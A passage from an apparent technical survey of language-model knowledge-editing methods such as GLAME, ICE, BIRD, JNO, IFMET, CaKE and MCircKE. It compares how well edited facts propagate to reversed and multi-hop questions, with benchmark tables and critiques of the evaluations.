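| GPT-2 XL | MQuAKE | 23.2% | 26.4% | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MQuAKE | 24.4% | 35.5% | 34.0% | 42.0% |

MAKE beat ROME and MEMIT in every comparison except on MQuAKE with GPT-2 XL, where ROME was slightly ahead. However, the scores without an edit are suspiciously high. Qwen2.5 was marked correct on 24.4% of MQuAKE questions before any edit, when it should almost never give the post-edit answer, so the scoring may count some wrong answers as correct. The gains over other editors are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

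On CounterFactPlus with GPT-J, Park and colleagues list GLAME at 33.04% and MAKE at 32.78%. They evidently copied GLAME's figure from Zhang and colleagues' paper, since it is identical to the one published there and has no margin of error. ROME scored nearly four points higher in that paper than in Park and colleagues' own runs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. MAKE beat ROME by 6.8 points in its own paper, and GLAME beat it by 3.4 in its own. On this evidence, the outside graph offers no clear advantage for facts the model already knows.

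Most of MAKE's gain comes from the associations with the new object. On CounterFactPlus with GPT-2 XL, the full method scored 26.2%. The score fell only to 25.5% without the term for the old object, but to 21.9% without the term for the new object and to 20.5%, about the same as MEMIT, without the suffix. Park and colleagues also sampled text after each suffix and found that "also known as the" most often led the model to mention the answer to the multi-hop question, so the model was recalling relevant facts. They compared the suffixes on the same dataset they used for the main results, so the score for the best one may be slightly too high.

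### Errors in the graph and in the model

GLAME depends on finding the right entry in the graph. Its test datasets all came from Wikidata and include the entry for each edited entity, so the experiments didn't test this step, which an ordinary user would face. For an edit that makes someone a citizen of Georgia, for instance, GLAME could easily retrieve facts about the American state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance may suffer where the graph is sparse or low-quality, but they didn't test how much.

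The graph network's design may matter more in such cases. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) compared several designs on a different task. A network with a separate transformation for each relation did best on a clean, well-connected graph, while designs that treat relations as geometric operations suited noisy and sparse ones.

An outdated graph entry is harder to notice in GLAME than in K-Edit. If the graph still listed Akihito, who abdicated in 2019, as Japan's emperor, K-Edit would write a false sentence that someone could read and delete. GLAME would mix Akihito's vector with dozens of others, leaving no sentence to check. But the mixing might make the error less harmful, since one wrong neighbour among 40 has a limited effect on the sum.

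The graph may also be right where the model is wrong. Suppose the graph lists Naruhito, the current emperor of Japan, but the model still names Akihito. GLAME takes the connection from the graph and changes the value only for Lena's key. Even if this edit worked perfectly, the model would name Naruhito as the head of Lena's state and Akihito as the head of Japan's. Avoiding this contradiction would take a separate edit to the fact about Japan. As with K-Edit, the graph can conflict with other edits.

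MAKE can't conflict with the model in this way, but it copies the model's mistakes. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the model continues "France, also known as the" with "French Alps or the Côte d'Azur". When the model has little or no knowledge of the new object, as with a company founded last month, the suffix elicits nothing useful and MAKE falls back on the ordinary loss. Park and colleagues expect larger models to have this problem less often.

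GLAME would do only somewhat better with a new company. The graph could supply its founder and headquarters, but their vectors still come from the language model. Those vectors would be informative if the founder were well known, but would add little beyond the spelling of an unfamiliar name.

Once the subgraph is prepared, using it adds little to the running time. GLAME takes about seven seconds per edit on GPT-J, compared with five for ROME. This excludes the time spent retrieving facts from Wikidata, the step that MAKE avoids. GLAME needs about 48 GB of GPU memory.

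## Adding consistency terms to the editing loss

GLAME's loss rewards only the word "Japan", so it doesn't penalise a model that still names Brazil's president as Lena's head of state. Several methods add a consistency term to the loss, which measures a disagreement between two of the model's predictions or internal vectors. Training then reduces the disagreement and the error on the edit together. (Deductive Closure Training also checks consistency, but only when it labels its training statements.)

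Some consistency terms only protect old knowledge and don't help an edit propagate. ROME's term is one of these, and it compares the model's predictions for the prompt "Lena is a" before and after the edit. If an edit changes Lena's citizenship and nothing else, a protective term is at its minimum because everything it compares has stayed the same. A term that spreads the change is still positive, because the model still names the head of state of her old country, which conflicts with her new citizenship.

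### With and without the fact in the prompt

A model that has fully learned a fact shouldn't need a reminder of it in the prompt. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, turned this idea into a training objective. Despite its name, their method, ICE, changes the weights and uses the prompt only during training. If c is a text that states the new fact, q a question and θ the weights, the edited model should satisfy

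$$p_\theta(x\mid c,q)=p_\theta(x\mid q)$$

for every answer x. This condition is not enough by itself. A model that ignored its prompt would satisfy it perfectly while still calling Lena Brazilian. ICE therefore combines it with ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal L=D_{KL}\big(\delta_{x^*}\,\|\,p_\theta(x\mid q)\big)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(x\mid q)\big)$$

In the first term, δ puts all the probability on the requested answer x\*, here "Japan". The second term compares the model's predictions with and without the fact in its prompt, and λ is the weight on this term.

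Both predictions in the second term depend on the weights, so training could reduce the term in the wrong direction, by teaching the model to disregard c. To prevent this, ICE treats the prediction with the prompt as a constant during each training step s:

$$\theta_{s+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_s}(x\mid c,q)\,\|\,p_\theta(x\mid q)\big)$$

After the step, ICE recalculates the target with the new weights, whereas the teacher in context distillation keeps the original weights throughout. If training changes the whole model, a fixed teacher also requires a second copy of the weights in memory, while ICE needs only one copy in total.

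Qi and colleagues chose a moving target because putting the fact in the prompt may not fully change the original model's answer. In the earlier example of Lena's head of state, the student, without the fact, gave "president" 45 times the probability of "emperor". The teacher, with the fact, gave "emperor" about 5 times the probability of "president", so the prompt multiplied the odds of "emperor" by 240. With a fixed teacher, the student would stop at about 5 to 1. With a moving target, a student that reached those odds would get a new target, which would be 1,280 to 1 if the prompt still multiplied the odds by 240. Training settles only when the prompt no longer changes the answer.

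A moving teacher helps when the model gives an entailed fact only moderate probability, but it could do harm when a consequence is only probable. If the original model gave a 60% probability to Lena speaking Japanese, a fixed teacher would pass on that uncertainty, whereas a moving one could push the student towards certainty.

ICE shows the model the context, the question and the requested answer, and samples a continuation. It then trains the model to produce the answer and the continuation without the context. Qi and colleagues prove that if the model samples continuations without the context, the objective is equivalent to plain fine-tuning, because a model has nothing to learn from text that already matches its own predictions. In their experiments, they used GPT-4 to write the contexts and clipped the gradients to keep the weights close to their original values.

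They also argue that the second term preserves unrelated knowledge. A sentence about Lena's citizenship shouldn't affect the answer to a question about Peru, so the two predictions already agree and training shouldn't change them. However, this holds only for questions included in training. The gradient comes from questions about the edit, and the resulting weight change can still alter the answer about Peru.

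The same limit applies to propagation. The second term would spread the edit if q were about Lena's head of state, but q is about her citizenship. The emperor enters the training text only if a sampled continuation mentions him. ICE did very poorly on multi-hop questions when Gao and colleagues tested it on MQuAKE, so requiring agreement on the edited fact evidently doesn't produce agreement on the facts it entails. This may be because those facts enter the training text only by chance.

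### A fact and its reverse

The reversal curse can also affect edits. A model edited to say that Paris is the capital of England may still fail to answer "Paris" when asked for England's capital. *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BAKE, a benchmark that tests for this failure, and BIRD, an editing method designed to reduce it.

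BAKE tests the reversed fact with open questions and yes/no questions. An open question, such as "What is the capital of England?", has a single correct answer. Lena's edit can't be tested this way, because "Who is a citizen of Japan?" has millions of correct answers. For relations like hers, BAKE uses only yes/no questions, such as "Is Lena one of Japan's citizens?" One of its two datasets has 4,694 invented edits with both kinds of question, and the other has 3,184 edits with only yes/no questions. Ma and colleagues kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the old answer, so every model's score starts at zero.

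They later extended the test to newer models. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the dataset with both kinds of question. IKE is a form of in-context editing that adds worked examples to the prompt.

| Editor | New object likelier than old | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| MEMIT | 97.7% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
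| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| IKE, in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

Edits to the weights almost never carried over to the open question. Most left the probability of the correct reverse answer unchanged or slightly lower. Results for Qwen3 8B were nearly the same, at 0.3% for ROME and 48.2% for IKE. The model can therefore often reverse a fact in its prompt, but not one just edited into its weights. Ma and colleagues also found that a model edited with ROME or MEMIT and then given IKE's prompt did worse than the unedited model with the same prompt. They suspect that the weight change interferes with the model's use of context.

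The yes/no scores warrant more caution because the correct answer to all of these questions is "yes", so an edit that only made the model more likely to answer "yes" would raise the score. A fair test would include reversed statements that are false.

BIRD is a version of ROME with four more terms in the loss that sets the target vector z. It treats a relation as a step from one entity to another, so that the vector for Paris plus the vector for "is the capital of" should land near the vector for England, and a step back from England should land near Paris. If R(x) is the model's representation of x and R_z(s) is the subject's representation once z is in place, the terms for the new object o\* are

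$$\mathcal L_1=M\big[R_z(s)+R(r)-R(o^*)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_2=M\big[R(o^*)+R(r^{-1})-R_z(s)\big]$$

where r⁻¹ is the reversed relation and M measures the size of the mismatch, averaged over several random openings. Two more terms, 𝓛₃ and 𝓛₄, have the same form with the old object, France, and BIRD makes their mismatch larger:

$$\mathcal L_{final}=\mathcal L+\alpha\big[\mathcal L_1+\mathcal L_2-\beta(\mathcal L_3+\mathcal L_4)\big]$$

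𝓛 is ROME's own loss, α sets the weight of all four terms, and β sets how strongly BIRD pushes the old fact away.

BIRD improved the yes/no scores in every setting that Ma and colleagues tried, but edited models still did poorly on the open questions. When Ma and colleagues raised α on 300 examples, the yes/no score rose at first and then fell rapidly. They attribute the fall to interference with learning the edit itself.

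BIRD probably fails on open questions because all four terms adjust z, the value that the model retrieves when it processes "Paris". The question "What is the capital of England?" doesn't contain that word, so the model never retrieves the edited value while computing its answer. The yes/no question contains both names, which is consistent with ROME alone getting about a third of those questions right.

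The terms themselves may also ask for something other than a reversible relation. If M is a squared distance, the value of R_z(s) that minimises 𝓛₁ + 𝓛₂ is

$$R_z(s)=R(o^*)+\tfrac12\big(R(r^{-1})-R(r)\big)$$

If the geometry were consistent, the step back would be the opposite of the step forward, and this would simplify to R(o\*) − R(r). But a language model may well give "is the capital of" and "has as its capital" similar vectors, since they share most of their words. Those two vectors would then nearly cancel, and the terms would mostly pull the representation of Paris towards that of England, regardless of the relation between them.

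Other work supports the explanation about storage. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words in any order and so have no built-in preference for one direction. An update fitted to one key can still fail in these models when the question comes from the other side, and the paper's editor installs keys from both sides of the statement. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, which studies training rather than editing, finds that a model learns to reverse a fact only if training explicitly makes it predict the source entity. None of BIRD's terms makes the model predict "Paris", but a derived edit that changes England's capital from London to Paris would do so directly.

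Whether a single edit can ever reach its reverse unaided may depend on how the model came to store its facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on synthetic knowledge graphs and found that a bilinear structure emerged in their hidden states. In such a structure, a relation works like a matrix A between two entity vectors, and the score for a fact is

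$$s^{T}A\,o=o^{T}A^{T}s$$

The right-hand side scores the reversed fact with the same numbers, so anything that raises one score raises the other. In models with this structure, an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse and to logically dependent facts, while edits to models without it failed to carry over. This is encouraging about what weights can represent, but it doesn't provide a way to edit a model already trained on ordinary text.

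### What a single edit does to its neighbours

ICE and BIRD each compare two versions of one fact. But an edit usually entails several other facts, and a change that helps these may harm nearby facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measured both effects together, then proposed a loss that addresses both.

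For each RippleEdits edit, the team listed facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. When the US president changes from Biden to Trump, the first lady should change too, but the capital and currency shouldn't. They then applied only the requested edit to GPT-J. The propagation rate is the share of facts in the first list that the edited model gets right. The damage rate is the share of facts in the second list that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

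| Editor, GPT-J | Propagation rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

PMET is another locate-then-edit method. The propagation rates may again reflect lenient scoring. The damage rates are more surprising, and if anything they are too low, because the total includes facts that GPT-J didn't know before the edit, which can't be counted as damaged.

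These results are consistent with the same editors' good locality scores on CounterFact, because those scores cover facts about other subjects. The facts to preserve here are mostly about the edit's own subject, and Lena's key is the same whether a sentence goes on to mention her citizenship or her mother. AlphaEdit's projection can't protect these facts, because it protects keys from a sample of general text, and the edit has to change the output for Lena's own key. AlphaEdit had the highest damage rate of the five.

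To find out what affects how well an edit works, the team divided the edits into three equal groups, once for each of three measures.

- Key proximity is the cosine between the edit's key and a neighbouring fact's key. Propagation was highest at medium proximity, while damage rose steadily with proximity to the facts to preserve.
- Gradient similarity is much the same as Qin and colleagues' GradSim, computed on the edited layers. For most editors, higher similarity went with better propagation, but it had little to do with damage.
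- Density measures how tightly the keys of the preserved facts cluster. Denser clusters went with more damage and no comparable gain in propagation.

The team describes these patterns as correlations. Propagation probably drops when keys are very close because both facts then receive nearly the same change, even if they need different new answers.

### Planning the targets together

Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), the study's own method, has four steps.

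1. List the neighbours. Rules from ChainEdit produce the entailed facts, and a language model is prompted for relations of the same subject that don't depend on the edit.
2. Optimise one target vector for the edit and one for each entailed fact, all at the same time.
3. Check whether the targets would produce the right answers, and refuse the edit if they wouldn't.
4. Write the targets into the weights with AlphaEdit's projection.

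The new loss belongs to the second step. With i = 0 for the edit and i = 1 to m for the entailed facts, it is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i}-\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

where k_i is a fact's key, v_i its planned target, o_i\* its new object and W the current weight matrix.

The first sum spreads the edit by making each target produce its own new answer, which has the same effect as writing derived edits.

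The second sum is protective. It penalises the distance between each target and the value that the matrix returns now, and the penalty grows with

$$d_i=\max_{n}\,\lvert\cos(k_i,k_n)\rvert$$

where n runs over the facts to preserve. The reason for this is that a key k_n close to k_i picks up part of the change. Split it into a multiple of k_i and a remainder, k_n = a k_i + e. If the weight change Δ moves the edited fact's value by r_i, it moves the preserved fact's value by

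$$\Delta k_n=a\,r_i+\Delta e$$

With a = 0.8 and a small second part, the preserved fact receives 80% of the change meant for the edit. A smaller r_i therefore means less damage.

The third sum keeps targets close together when their keys are close, with

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\lVert k_i-k_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. It neither names a new answer nor defends an old one. Its purpose is to make the planned targets possible to write with a modest change. If the edited matrix W + Δ returns every target exactly, then

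$$\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert\le\lVert W+\Delta\rVert\,\lVert k_i-k_j\rVert$$

If two keys are 0.1 apart and their targets are 5 apart, the matrix has to stretch that difference by a factor of 50. It stretches the difference between any other keys that differ in the same direction by the same factor, including the keys of facts that should not change. On the 839 edits in the test set, the third sum reduced the size of the weight change on Llama 3 8B from 2.43 to 1.96.

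Making the targets similar risks making the answers similar too. If the keys for Lena's head of state and her country's capital were close, pulling the targets together could make the model answer "Tokyo" to both questions. The check in the third step guards against this. JNO calculates the average loss per token of each new answer and counts a target as failed if that loss exceeds 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 25% per token. It refuses the edit if the edit's own target fails or if the targets for more than one entailed fact fail.

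### Results on RippleEdits

The team applied the 839 edits, all from the popular subset, in batches of ten without undoing any. Every editor received the same lists of neighbouring facts. The editor SAKE steers the model's activations. The last two columns cover facts that should stay the same.

| Llama 3 8B | Reliability | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
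|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9% | 62.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% | 55.6% | 47.3% |
| GLAME | 98.7% | 63.1% | 48.6% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| SAKE | 99.1% | 62.5% | 49.3% | 66.4% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| SUIT | 98.7% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 68.5% | 58.2% | 47.6% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
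| JNO without the protective sum | 94.8% | 70.8% | 56.3% | 71.5% | 56.1% | 44.6% |
| JNO without the sum over pairs | 95.0% | 61.2% | 47.4% | 62.7% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9% | 66.4% | 52.5% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 57.2% |

JNO beat the next best editor by about 5 to 9 points on the three propagation measures and by about 14 points on the two preservation measures. On GPT-J and Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead ranged from 4 to 14 points. The differences were much smaller on CounterFact and ZsRE, which hardly test entailed facts. With Llama 3 on CounterFact, JNO scored 76.6% on facts that should not change, compared with 75.0% for the next best editor.

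In the ablations, removing each term hurts the metric it was meant to improve. Without the sum over pairs, JNO's logical generalization falls to 61.2%, about what AlphaEdit gets from the same derived facts. Without the protective sum, its relation specificity falls to 56.1%, also about the same as AlphaEdit's. So writing the neighbours along with the edit isn't enough to explain JNO's lead, and each term accounts for a different part of it. The ablations don't show whether the penalty needs to depend on nearby preserved facts. The factor 1 + d_i can at most double the penalty, and a plain penalty on large changes might do nearly as well.

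JNO refused 3.7% of the edits on Llama 3, or about 31 of the 839. The team counted these edits in every score, with the model left unedited on those facts, which accounts for the drop in reliability from 98.9% to 96.2%. Leaving them out could have made JNO look better than it is, because an editor can refuse the hard cases. The team also gave AlphaEdit and SAKE a check that refused the same share of edits, and JNO still did better.

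The size of the gain from refusing so few edits is harder to explain. If the test questions are spread evenly over the edits, refusing 3.7% of the edits can add at most 3.7 points to the preservation measures and should slightly lower the propagation measures. But all five measures rose by 5 to 7 points. The rest of the gain must come from the edits that JNO did make. Because all edits accumulate in the same weights, a few badly planned ones could damage many others, though 31 edits would have to do a great deal of damage to account for the gain. The team also chose the threshold of 1.4 and the limit of one failure based on scores from the same test set and model, so the benefit may be smaller on new data.

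Without refusals, JNO still leads on every measure of propagation and preservation except subject aliasing, where it scores 67.7% to SUIT's 68.5%. That version would be appropriate for someone who has to make every edit, since refusing an edit leaves the outdated fact in the model.

### Dependence on the list of neighbours

The objection to ChainEdit also applies to JNO. JNO's derived facts come from the same kind of rules as the logical generalization questions, and its list of facts to preserve may overlap with what relation specificity tests. This doesn't explain JNO's lead, because the team used no test questions or answers to build the lists and the other editors also had the lists. But it does mean the 72.1% partly measures how well JNO stores facts it received directly.

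The lists also contain mistakes. On RippleEdits, the language model flagged about one in 20 derived facts and 3.2% of the facts to preserve as invalid. To test the effect of such errors, the team replaced a share of the listed facts with facts of the same type from other edits.

| Facts replaced | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 58.2% | 72.4% | 63.8% |
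| 10% | 70.4% | 56.7% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 67.6% | 54.1% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 64.8% | 51.6% | 63.9% | 53.5% |

Even with three in ten facts replaced, JNO scored higher on these four measures than any other editor did with clean lists. But these replacements are probably milder than real errors. A derived fact borrowed from another edit may well be correct for that edit, so writing it does little harm beyond displacing the right fact. A bad rule would instead produce a false claim about the people concerned, such as that Lena's husband is Japanese.

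If a fact is on neither list, the loss doesn't protect it or push it towards its new answer. The team points out that two edited models can agree on every listed fact and still differ on an unlisted one, so success on the lists doesn't guarantee success on other facts. For example, if the rules produce nothing about Lena's head of state, no term in JNO's loss compares the old president with her new citizenship.

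## Making later reasoning steps use the new fact

Like every method that writes derived facts, JNO needs a list of consequences before it starts. It wouldn't need one if the edited model could work out each consequence when a question required it. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the new fact and continue from there, but a model that answers immediately has to take both steps inside the network, without writing out the bridge entity. Several editing methods therefore try to write the new fact in a place or form that the second step can use.

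### How the network answers a two-hop question

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work to describe three stages in how a model completes a prompt such as "The head of state of the country of which Lena is a citizen is".

1. Early layers work out the bridge entity, Japan, and encode it in the hidden state at the end of the description "the country of which Lena is a citizen".
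2. Middle layers carry the bridge entity and the second relation, "head of state", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later layers look up that relation for that entity and produce the answer.

They tested this account with activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal state during a run and checks whether the output changes accordingly. One prompt asks for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. If the state at the last token encodes France, replacing France with China there should change the answer to the renminbi. Swapping the country this way worked in 85% of cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Swapping the relation, for example from currency to capital, worked in about 56% and 55% of cases, respectively.

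Unedited models also fail many two-hop questions even when they can recall both facts. In Llama 3, Yao and colleagues detected the bridge entity at the last token for 67.8% of correctly answered questions, on average from layer 13 of 32. For some failed questions, the model never used the bridge entity successfully, however the question described it. They detected the entity in only 17.7% of these cases, on average from layer 21, which is probably too late for the remaining layers to use it. Copying the bridge entity's representation to the last token repaired many of these failures. In other cases, the bridge entity reached the last token but the model still answered incorrectly, and strengthening the entity's signal helped more than copying it.

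### Two-hop edit prompts in IFMET

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found the same order in GPT-J. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state in any layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. At the last token of a two-hop prompt, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in layers 17 to 19 made the answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect.

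This is why the position of the edited fact in the chain matters. Suppose Lena founded a firm called Norte, and someone asks what country Norte's founder is a citizen of. Locate-then-edit methods store her new citizenship in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, under a key that the model computes when it processes her name. The question doesn't contain her name, so the model identifies the founder as Lena only after those layers, and the deeper layers still supply the old answer, "Brazil".

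Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET on two sets of about 300 two-hop questions. When the edited fact was the first hop, GPT-J answered 64.3% correctly. When the edited fact was the second hop, GPT-J answered only 2.9% correctly, although the unedited model had answered 41.7% of those questions correctly with the original facts.

Their editor, IFMET, adds a second round of editing in deeper layers.

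1. Write the edit into layers 3 to 8 in the usual way, using the prompt "Lena is a citizen of".
2. Find a fact that leads to the edit's subject, such as (Norte, founder, Lena). It can come from Wikidata or from the model itself.
3. Combine the two facts into a longer prompt, "The founder of Norte is a citizen of".
4. Compute a second weight change that makes the model complete this prompt with "Japan". This change applies to layers 16 to 20, with the key taken at the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of a name.

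Both rounds solve the same kind of least-squares problem as MEMIT. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 MQuAKE questions, grouped by where in the chain the edits fall. The "no edit" column shows how often the original model already gave the new answer.

| Position of the edits, GPT-J | No edit | PMET | IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | 6.0% | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Middle only | 16.9% | 16.1% | 15.3% |
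| End of the chain | 7.0% | 6.5% | 33.4% |
| All questions | 7.7% | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| All questions, step by step | 6.8% | 17.0% | 31.0% |

The gain is largest at the end of the chain, as the explanation predicts. The gain at the start may have the same cause, because that group includes chains in which both the first and second facts were edited. The unedited model scored 42.8% on the original facts when reasoning step by step.

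An ablation supports using one-hop prompts to edit the shallow layers and two-hop prompts to edit the deep ones. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Writing the one-hop prompt into the deep layers gave 17.7%, and writing the two-hop prompt into the shallow layers gave 15.1%. The second round alone reached 23.1%, but the model then preferred the new object on only 66.6% of direct questions. The full method also lowered the share of neighbouring facts left unchanged from 78.6% to 69.9%.

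The main doubt is whether the preceding facts overlap with the test questions. Zhang and colleagues restricted these facts to relations that occur in MQuAKE, and they don't mention removing the ones that the test questions use. If the test asks about Norte's founder, IFMET may already have written the answer to that exact question into the model. It would be useful to test the model on a description that the editor never used, such as "Rui's business partner". The concern is somewhat smaller because accuracy fell only from 28.4% to 26.9% when LLaMA-2-7B supplied the preceding facts itself, and it remained well above PMET's 16.4%.

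### Practice questions in CaKE

Yao and colleagues describe editors like ROME and MEMIT as adding a correction that switches on only for the edited subject:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{out}(x)=Wx+G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

Here x is the input to the edited layer, W is the layer's original weight matrix, and δ(x) is the correction. G(x) is 1 when x represents the edited subject and 0 otherwise. Some editing methods, such as WISE, apply the correction in a late layer, which changes the answer to a direct question but is too late for a second reasoning step to use the new fact.

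CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) has another language model write practice questions that can't be answered without using the new fact internally, then fine-tunes the edited model on them without choosing a layer. To keep test answers from leaking into the training text, the questions give entities temporary, invented features. In one question, Japan is coloured green and the model must name the capital of the green country, so it has to identify Japan from this description before it can answer.

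The table gives multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE's invented edits. Yao and colleagues used their own re-implementation of IFMET.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 10.1% | – |
| MEMIT | 11.5% | – |
| ROME | 17.6% | – |
| IFMET | 23.2% | – |
| LoRA | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| CaKE | 57.3% | 65.4% |

CaKE doubled LoRA's score on the smaller model, though its lead shrank to 12 points on the larger one. It also scored more than twice as high as the unedited model, which was presumably tested on the original facts. Editing should not by itself make a model reason better with new facts than it did with old ones. The practice questions may have taught the model to handle two-hop questions in general, or the training text may have made some answers easier to produce.

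### Editing the circuit in MCircKE

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) object that CaKE relies on suitable data to change the right parts of the network, without ensuring that it does. Their method, MCircKE, first identifies those parts, then trains only them.

1. Join the original facts into a multi-hop prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. Write a corrupted version with another person, here Lionel Messi.
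2. Score every connection between the network's attention heads and feed-forward layers by how much it contributes to the difference between the two outputs.
3. Keep the connections with the highest scores, for example 4,000 in GPT-2 Large. These form the circuit.
4. Train LoRA corrections on the edit, only for modules in the circuit.

The score for a connection e is

$$\phi(e)\approx\big(x_e^{clean}-x_e^{corrupt}\big)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\mathcal L(x(k/m))}{\partial x_e}$$

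where x_e is the signal on the connection and 𝓛 the loss. The sum averages the gradient at m = 5 points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. A single gradient could miss an important connection whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the signal up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the signal rises from 0 to 2. At 2 the gradient is zero, although the output has changed by 1. At the five points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true change.

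In GPT-2 Large, the attention heads that mattered mainly for the bridge entity had a median layer of 23, and those that mattered mainly for the final answer had a median layer of 31. But of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 31 contributed to both, so the two steps are only partly separate.

| Multi-hop accuracy | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
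| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

MCircKE beat CaKE on every model without practice questions, though by only three points on GPT-J. Adding CaKE's data to MCircKE on GPT-2 Large raised accuracy on four-hop questions from 41.5% to 49.3% but lowered it on two-hop questions from 67.9% to 54.1%.

The choice of circuit made a large difference. In a test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, training the circuit gave 67.7%, compared with 39.3% for the whole network, 26.0% for only the feed-forward layers, and 15.1% for an equally large random set of connections.

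However, MCircKE finds each circuit using the original version of the chain it is later tested on, so it has the test question in advance, though not the new answer. Someone who updates Lena's citizenship can't know whether a user will later ask about the head of state, the capital or the currency. Circuits for different chains overlapped more than random sets would, so a circuit found with one question may work for others. Zhao and colleagues suggest reusing circuits to save computation, but they didn't report how well an edit propagates when the circuit comes from a different question.

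They also tested locality only on two general benchmarks, where scores moved by at most 0.24 points. Those scores are weak evidence that an edit about Lena leaves other people's citizenship unchanged. They made only one edit at a time and leave open whether thousands of edits could use the same attention heads without interfering with each other.

### Written-object questions and bridge questions

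Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, a single-author preprint, argues that ordinary multi-hop scores mix two very different tasks. For Lena's edit, they are:

- Written-object questions, such as "Of which country is the founder of Norte a citizen?" The answer, "Japan", is the object that the editor wrote into the model.
- Bridge questions, such as "Who heads the state of which Lena is a citizen?" Here Japan is only the bridge entity, and the answer is a fact that the model already stored.

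Bridge accuracy is the share of bridge questions that the edited model answers correctly without writing out its reasoning. It is rarely the main influence on the usual average. Of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases in Shi's main test of Qwen2.5-7B, 241 were written-object questions. After plain fine-tuning, the three models tested answered 81–89% of such questions correctly, but each answered only 30% of 213 bridge questions correctly.

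AlphaEdit has the opposite problem. Qwen2.5 edited with AlphaEdit answered 58% of two-hop questions correctly when only the first fact was edited, but only 9% when only the second was. Its bridge accuracy was 53%, close to the 54% that the unedited model scored on the same chains with their original facts. Its overall score was only 19% because most of the questions required the edited fact in the second hop.

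This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why shallow edits fail, and with Park, Kim and Jo's results, in which AlphaEdit did far better on Compositionality I than on Compositionality II. AlphaEdit's low scores on MQuAKE are therefore partly due to the mix of questions, and they understate how well it handles questions like the one about Lena's head of state.

### Where the second hop finds the bridge entity

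To find out why fine-tuning fails on bridge questions, Shi first studied unedited models, using prompts that describe the bridge entity without naming it. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state in one layer with the model's hidden state at the entity's name in a neutral sentence. In Lena's case, the neutral sentence was "This is about Japan."

On chains outside the test set, the replacement raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. This was 60–90% of the accuracy from naming the entity in the prompt, which was 22–34%. The scores are low partly because Shi didn't check whether the models knew the second fact. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement worked best in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Blocking all attention to the bridge from layer 24 onwards preserved 99% of correct answers, compared with 86% when the block began at layer 22. Later tokens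 therefore take information from the bridge until about layer 24.

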